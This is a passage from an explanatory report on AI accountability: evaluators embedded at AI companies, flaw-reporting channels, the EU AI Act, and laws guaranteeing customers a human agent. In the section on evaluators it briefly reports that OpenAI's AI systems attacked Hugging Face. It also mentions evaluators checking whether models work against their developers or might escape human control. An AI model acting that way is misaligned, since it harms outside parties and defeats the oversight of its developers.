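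The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a separate state audit. The auditors credited the city with publishing guidance on generative AI and starting to assess the risks of its tools, but some of those assessments are voluntary, and the city relies on agencies to report which AI systems they use. If a benefits office leaves a tool off its list, a claimant is unlikely to find out that the tool affected her payments.

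### Incident databases and flaw reports

Outside government, several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, which is public and open to submissions from anyone, takes most of its cases from news coverage, and the OECD runs a monitor that also draws on the news. These collections help researchers and journalists find earlier examples of a fault. They contain little about faults that reporters haven't yet covered, and the people who run them can't make a company change its product.

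People who find a flaw in an AI model often have no clear place to report it, and testing the model may break the developer's terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a reporting channel modeled on computer security, where researchers have long been able to report a program's weaknesses to its maker, sometimes for a reward.

Longpre and colleagues recommended a standard report form and rules for responsible testing, so that developers can tell a serious report from a vague one. They wanted developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. They also wanted a shared system for passing reports on, because different companies' models often have the same flaw, and a report to only one developer might leave the others' users at risk.

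Shared reporting would help in the hospital case, because 20 hospitals have the same fault and each sees only a few examples. But a good report identifies the system and describes how it failed, and the nurse has only one unexplained rejection and can't name the tool. She would need someone to investigate for her, such as a nurses' union that collected similar rejections from its members and noticed that they all came from the same state. The proposal would make the union's report much more likely to reach a developer who would read it, but the union would still have to investigate.

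AI may also fill a reporting channel with useless reports, as the maintainer of curl found. A standard form makes bad reports quicker to reject, though AI can fill it in too.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives each organisation in the nurse's story a duty to pass on information. It treats most AI tools for screening job applicants as high-risk. An employer using such a tool must tell candidates about it, monitor how it works, and inform the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk. The provider, here the vendor, must keep collecting information on how its product performs after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

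Anyone who believes that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. If a high-risk system played a part in a decision that seriously affected someone, that person can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

These rules would deal with the nurse's first problem, because the hospital would have to tell her that the tool exists. If she then asked for an explanation, the word "unlicensed" would probably show her the mistake. The duty to report incidents would help her less, because the Act reserves it for serious harm, such as death, major damage to property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Racial discrimination by a tool could qualify, but a failure to read certain licence numbers might not.

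The duties also start at different times. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under that proposal, the rules for hiring tools would take effect by December 2027 at the latest.

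On that timetable, the general right to complain takes effect before the employer and the vendor have most of the duties that a rejected candidate would want to complain about. The right to an explanation has the same problem, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Until those duties apply, candidates in Europe must rely on other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law, which give some of them a way to question an automated decision.

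### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Some AI developers have started to let outsiders look for faults from inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, workspace in its offices and access to its internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information could help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this information and tell the public what they conclude.

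The evaluators act as intermediaries between the company and everyone outside it. They can hear staff concerns and see records that no outsider could request, but what they pass on depends on their agreement with the company.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, after the company's AI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, and the table compares three of the arrangements.

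| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length or size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may remove from reports | Sensitive information in categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
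| Further limit on publishing | None announced | Conversations with employees, unless OpenAI confirms the content or Apollo can establish it independently | Any result about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but does decide whether information belongs in one of the protected categories. The company has compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. However, bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change, while METR can publish a warning that Anthropic is free to ignore.

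The first report under close access shows how much the right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

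Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, unlike a minister whose caseworker doesn't pass on a complaint. But they still have to trust METR's judgement. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, she points out, and companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to check. Accountants can inspect a company's books in private because their profession has agreed on what to look for. AI evaluators are still working that out, and other researchers can't correct their methods without seeing the evidence. Some details, such as those that would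 help someone build a weapon, are still worth keeping secret, but a company's wish to stay ahead of its rivals is a weaker reason to withhold evidence about a public risk.

OpenAI's arrangements have drawn more criticism. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI makes significant cuts, Transluce can say so publicly, but it can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

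Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected most to the limits on talking with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". By her reading, only two of the four organisations could speak to employees, and none could see messages staff send each other on Slack. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation.

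This rule matters because warnings tend to start without approval from senior colleagues. Colleen Taylor, the Robodebt compliance officer, had no such approval when she began writing her emails. An OpenAI employee in her position might say nothing, knowing that management would hear about a conversation with assessors. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. It also noted that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work.

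Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the organisations chosen and the questions they would study, but concluded that the access fell short of what Altman had promised. He was least convinced that Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, would act as an outside check. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thought the arrangement looked like contract work. Goodfire may well help OpenAI find faults sooner, which is useful even if the public learns little.

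Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions. This gives evaluators a little leverage, since a company that often refuses will look as if it has something to hide. But the company also decides whether to invite evaluators back, which gives them a reason to avoid displeasing it. Party brokers who owed their positions to headquarters had a similar reason to avoid displeasing headquarters.

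Even an evaluator with full access would probably not hear about the nurse. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, and Apollo will look for signs that models are working against their developers. These risks are serious and no customer could report them, but evaluators can look for them without reading complaints from people a hospital has turned down.

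Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer at Hugging Face, has pointed out that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports. In the hospital case, the model might read every licence number correctly when an evaluator tests it at the developer's office, because the fault is in the vendor's instruction to expect only digits, and the vendor has no evaluators.

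## Which rules and designs keep feedback reaching decision-makers?

The hospital that turned the nurse away could have found the fault without an evaluator by having a recruiter recheck a few rejected applications each month. That would have fixed the first of the six steps, noticing the problem. Somebody would still have had to voice it, record it, recognise the pattern, report it to decision-makers and act on it. Fixing one step may achieve little if the next one fails. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on the second step, voicing the problem, by giving customers a right to take their problem to a person.

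### California's 15 minutes

California's governor signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), it covers private businesses with more than $500 million in yearly revenue across the United States. During business hours, their customers in California must have a simple way to ask for a person, such as a spoken request or a menu option. The company must then make a "good faith effort" to connect the customer within 15 minutes or give her a specific time within one business day when somebody will contact her. Once connected, she shouldn't have to wait more than 15 minutes at a stretch or an hour in total.

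Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law doesn't let customers sue. It also doesn't define how to count violations. Suppose a company hides the button for reaching a person and 250 customers can't find it. If that counts as one violation, the penalty is at most $5,000, or 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. If it counts as 250, the maximum is about $2.5 million.

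The law covers only private businesses, so it doesn't apply to benefits offices. It also exempts credit bureaus, hospitals (even for billing), and phone and water services that comply with the state's own service rules. These gaps leave out some of the people who need the law most. Hirschman's argument implies that complaining matters most where people can't leave, and a patient halfway through treatment or a person with a mistake in her credit file usually can't.

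### What opponents said about the time limits

The version that legislators considered in March 2026 was much stricter. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), a comment from a free-market think tank, accepted that customers can find it hard to reach a person. But it called a five-minute deadline and a ten-minute limit on total hold time too rigid, and said gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's aims.

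California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which said the bill seemed to force online companies to open phone lines, even for free services. The coalition expected large costs and warned that deadlines would rush staff into mistakes and put customers' data at risk. For example, staff may need to check a caller's identity using documents that are easier to upload than to describe, and call recordings can accumulate sensitive information.

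Legislators addressed several of these objections. They extended the deadline, added the appointment option and required only a good-faith effort. Under the final law, a company without a phone line doesn't have to open one if customers can reach a person promptly some other way. The law also excludes free services.

The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored the bill, argued that chatbots trap people in loops when they need help with their health, work or basic needs. The union also wanted to protect its members' jobs, but customers seem to share the complaint. In a white paper by the polling company Ipsos that the Assembly committee cites, 35% of respondents said chatbots solved their problems effectively and 85% said they usually needed a person. Chatbots have improved since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

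InternetWorks, an industry group, predicted that companies would replace useful AI tools with static help pages to avoid the new duties, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). This is less likely under the final text, which covers phone lines whether or not a chatbot answers them. The group also repeated the warning that time limits would push staff to put speed ahead of solving the problem. That objection deserves more weight, because a worker with a queue to clear has less time to ask when a fault began or to write a careful note about it.

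### New York City's proposal

Three weeks after California's governor signed AB 1609, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a broader rule. Sundaram reports that it would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service system uses technology for all or substantially all of its communication. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that the rule would therefore cover phone menus as well as chatbots.

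Under the proposal, the city would presume that a company is breaking the rule if it runs an automated system and offers no way to reach a person. The company could rebut this presumption but would bear the burden of doing so. Brinsa describes the expected route as a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and tells her roughly how long the wait will be. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company may offer one of seven alternatives: the hours when staff work, a phone number, a live chat, a contact form, a number for texts, an email address, or the option to leave a message and be told when somebody will call back.

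| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Private businesses with revenue above $500 million | Any company doing business in the city |
| How a customer reaches a person | On request, within 15 minutes or by appointment | One step into a queue, or one of seven alternatives |
| What the company must count | Nothing | Contacts resolved without a transfer, and contacts from people who had used the system in the previous 72 hours |
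| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each later violation, plus restitution |
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | Proposed |

The city's proposal is the more interesting of the two for feedback because of its yearly counts. Repeat contacts can reveal some of the failures that a containment rate hides. In the earlier example, 350 customers gave up at the hidden button and 140 of them tried again. If half of those who tried again did so within 72 hours, the company would count 70 of them, or one in five of the customers it had failed. Someone reading that figure would know to investigate, but wouldn't know from the count what had gone wrong.

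The city's reasons for the rule include a 2023 Gartner survey that Brinsa cites. In the survey, customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. A double charge is a billing dispute, so the customers in the example would be among the customers whom chatbots served worst.

The rule was still a proposal on 17 November, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. The city had scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, said that the volume of comments would influence when the rule took effect and that companies would then get time to adapt.

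The same department enforces the city's law on hiring tools, under which it received two complaints in two years. Customers know when they are stuck in a loop, so this rule should produce more complaints. WilmerHale reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The department could use these resources to test companies' phone lines itself, the kind of proactive testing that the hiring law lacked.

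### Other rights to a person

In December 2025 Spain passed a customer service law that lets customers ask for a person and requires large companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. A bill in the New York State Senate would require companies with at least 100 employees and more than $50 million in revenue to connect callers to a person within five minutes. Two US senators have proposed that customer service agents say whether they are AI and transfer callers to a call centre in the United States on request. In *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, the consumer advocate Elliott (2026) calls for that right to be universal.

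Some narrower rules are already in place. In California, food delivery apps must offer a person when automation can't resolve a customer's problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *automation refunds and rights to a human*. New York State's *Telephone availability and answer standards; customer service center* requires cable television companies to have trained staff available to callers during business hours. Another state regulation, *Publicizing complaint procedures*, requires water companies to tell customers each year how to complain, and that they can go to the state's Public Service Commission if they are still dissatisfied. This yearly notice costs little and gives people a second route if the company ignores their first complaint.

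### What happens after someone answers

If AB 1609 forces the energy company to restore its clear button, more customers will get refunds, and staff will again hear about the double charge often enough to recognise a pattern.

But AB 1609 doesn't require the company to log what callers say, look for patterns or report them to anyone. It counts contractors as customer service agents, so the person who answers may work for another firm, follow a script and have no contact with the people who write the payment software. That person may also lack the authority to approve a refund, and Brinsa says that a company in this position has "simply staffed the dead end". Even a worker who can approve refunds may give them to 20 callers for the same double charge and have no way to report that the callers had the same problem.

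New York City's proposal has part of the same gap. Companies would log whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but Brinsa points out that those logs wouldn't show whether anyone corrected the charge or made the promised call.

The writer Cory Doctorow doubts that companies want to hear from customers at all. In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, Doctorow (2026) argues that a company that replaces a person with AI usually doesn't care whether the job is done well. He allows few exceptions, which is probably too harsh, since a company may sincerely overestimate its chatbot. But if he is right about even some companies, the law can make them provide a person without making them interested in what that person learns. A right to a person mainly secures help for individuals, and whether it also restores feedback to decision-makers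 depends on how the company organises its customer service.

### Asking people who said nothing

Many people never use the right to complain. Alan Andreasen and Arthur Best surveyed about 2,400 US households for a 1977 article in *Harvard Business Review* and found that people complained about fewer than half of the problems they noticed. A company can learn about the others by asking its customers. Telangana's calls to farmers showed that asking can work, though the state knew exactly what to ask about. The Social Security Administration could start by sending its survey to callers who dealt only with the automated service.

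Some people won't answer a survey, so a company should also read a random sample of the conversations that its chatbot counts as contained. With the hidden button, 350 of the 850 contained conversations ended with the customer giving up. An employee could read a random 50 of the 850 in an afternoon and would expect to find about 21 of those failures. Finding rare faults takes far more reading. If a fault appears in one conversation in 1,000, someone has to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

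Sampling can also find faults that the affected people don't know about. Suppose the hospital rejects 300 applicants a month, three of them because of the error with licence numbers. A recruiter who rechecks 30 rejections at random each month has a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three in any month, and an 85% chance of finding one within six months. Reading chatbot transcripts wouldn't find these errors, because the nurses never talked to a chatbot.

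US states already do something similar on a large scale for SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy food. They recheck a random sample of households that receive benefits and a second sample of people whose benefits they refused or stopped. These reviews find mistakes that nobody reported. The sampling is sound in principle, but the federal government can penalise a state for a high error rate, which gives the state a reason to find fewer errors. In 2017 Virginia paid about $7.1 million to settle federal allegations about its reporting of errors. For the same reason, a manager whose bonus depends on containment, the share of conversations the AI handles without passing them to a person, shouldn't choose who reads the transcripts.

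### Sending the dangerous cases first

A random sample would probably miss the 12 customers who said their new meters smelled of burning, so the company also needs a rule for passing on serious complaints.

Medicine has long had a rule that requires companies to report problems. In the United States, a drug maker that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must report it to the regulator within 15 days, without waiting for more cases. The rule can't help with cases the company never hears about. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Regulators still find dangerous drugs from these reports, because a small share of cases can be enough to raise suspicion. But they can't use the number of reports to work out how common a side effect is.

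If the energy company uses a model to score every message for danger, the main burden is checking false alarms. Suppose the company receives a million messages a year and the model wrongly flags 1% of them. To be sure of finding the 12 real warnings the model also flagged, someone would have to check about 10,000 false alarms, or 45 each working day, which is about one person's full-time job. The company could halve the work by flagging only the messages that scored highest, but it might then miss a customer who wrote calmly about "a funny smell".

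### Giving staff somewhere to report

Robodebt's complaint handlers could tick a box to flag systemic problems, but that didn't stop the scheme. On its own, a duty to report patterns could fail in the same way. Some staff would stay silent for fear of trouble, and others might tick the box on every case to protect themselves.

American aviation deals with workers' fear of reporting mistakes by sending the reports to NASA instead of to their bosses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns across reports and sends out alerts about hazards. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which is good evidence that people will describe even their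 own mistakes if they feel safe.

The number of accidents this has prevented is harder to measure, since aircraft and training have also improved. NASA can't order an airline to change anything, but pilots and airlines have an interest in preventing crashes. A benefits agency, by contrast, may save money when it makes a mistake, so a similar system for caseworkers would need a recipient with power over the agency, or at least the freedom to publish.

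### When an ombudsman can make a pattern expensive

Because an ombudsman sees complaints about many organisations, it may recognise a pattern that each of them has missed or ignored.

The best British example is payment protection insurance, which banks sold alongside loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it. The Financial Ombudsman Service received so many complaints that in 2008 it asked the regulator to deal with the problem as a whole. The regulator issued new rules in 2010, the banks challenged them in court and lost, and firms eventually repaid more than £38 billion. This success was slow, because the mis-selling had already gone on for years, but customers recovered far more than most could have won by arguing with their bank.

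Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service could make it expensive for banks to ignore complaints. Its decisions bind a firm if the customer accepts them, and it charged the banks a fee for nearly every case, whoever won, so ignoring thousands of complaints meant paying thousands of fees. The Australian and Dutch ombudsmen also had information about a serious problem, but they couldn't make ignoring it costly in this way. Officials misled Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman about Robodebt, and Dutch ministries treated their National Ombudsman's findings as an isolated case.

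An ombudsman still hears mainly from persistent people. If a company makes its chatbot exhausting enough, even they may give up before reaching the ombudsman, unless the ombudsman also accepts complaints from customers who couldn't get past the chatbot.

### Publishing the figures

Publishing complaint figures can put pressure on a company even without an ombudsman's involvement. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found that after the CFPB began publishing mortgage complaints, applications fell more at banks with more complaints in the area, especially where banks faced more competition. Publication let people who had never had a problem act on the experience of those who had. It would do much less for benefit claimants, who can't apply to a different office.

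Counting only complaints can also make the worse company look better. Suppose two companies each double-charge 1,000 customers. One makes complaining easy, receives 300 complaints and resolves 270. The other hides its complaint button, receives 100 and resolves 20. A regulator would do better to publish the number resolved as well, and to survey a sample of both companies' customers to find out how many had a problem but didn't complain.

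Companies would also have to keep comparable records. In 2022 California's financial regulator proposed that firms keep a written record of every complaint for at least five years, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *California DFPI proposes extensive rules relating to companies responses to consumer complaints* (2022). Each record would include a tracking number, the product involved and, for a spoken complaint, the name of the employee who documented it. This would make it harder for companies to lose a phone complaint before it enters the database.

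### What it costs to listen

A company can keep people on every contact, or let a chatbot handle most contacts and pay a few people to look for faults. To compare the two using invented costs, suppose the energy company has a million contacts a year. A contact costs $6 with staff and 50 cents with the chatbot, and a quarter of those who start with the chatbot go on to ask for a person. Five full-time listeners, who read conversations and phone customers, cost $80,000 each.

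| | Staff answer everyone | Chatbot first, staff on request | Chatbot first, staff on request, five listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | – | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Staff | $6.0 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Listeners | – | – | $0.4 million |
| **Total** | **$6.0 million** | **$2.0 million** | **$2.4 million** |

The listeners raise the cost of the automated service by a fifth, but it still costs 60% less than having staff answer everyone. If each listener reviews 40 conversations a day for 220 working days, the team covers 44,000 a year, or 4.4% of the total.

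Suppose 300 of the million contacts are about the double charge. If staff handled every contact, about 91 workers would each take 50 calls a day, and an average worker would hear of the fault three times in the year. The listeners would find about 13 cases between them, or two or three each. So a listener would hear about the fault nearly as often as a call-centre worker, and she would have time to ask questions and compare notes with four colleagues looking for the same thing. Software like Clio could also sort all million conversations cheaply and show the team where to look first.

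Having staff handle every contact works much better for the 12 customers with the burning smell, because all 12 would speak to somebody. The listeners' random sample would have only a 42% chance of including at least one of them, so the company would also need a danger filter and an easy way for anyone the filter missed to reach a person.

The harder problem is getting anyone to pay for the listeners. If they discover a fault that overcharged 1,000 customers by $80 each, the company has to return $80,000 that it might otherwise have kept. It may gain in the long run by losing fewer customers, but the manager who set up the team will see the refunds first. Restitution of the kind New York City proposes removes some of the company's benefit from not knowing about a fault, if someone eventually finds it.

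A benefits office could employ listeners on the same terms to phone people who stopped answering letters as well as those who complained. But if the listeners reported to the manager who ran the automated system, she could ignore them or cut their jobs, much as an AI company can decline to invite its evaluators back. They would be harder to ignore if parliament paid for them and received their reports directly.
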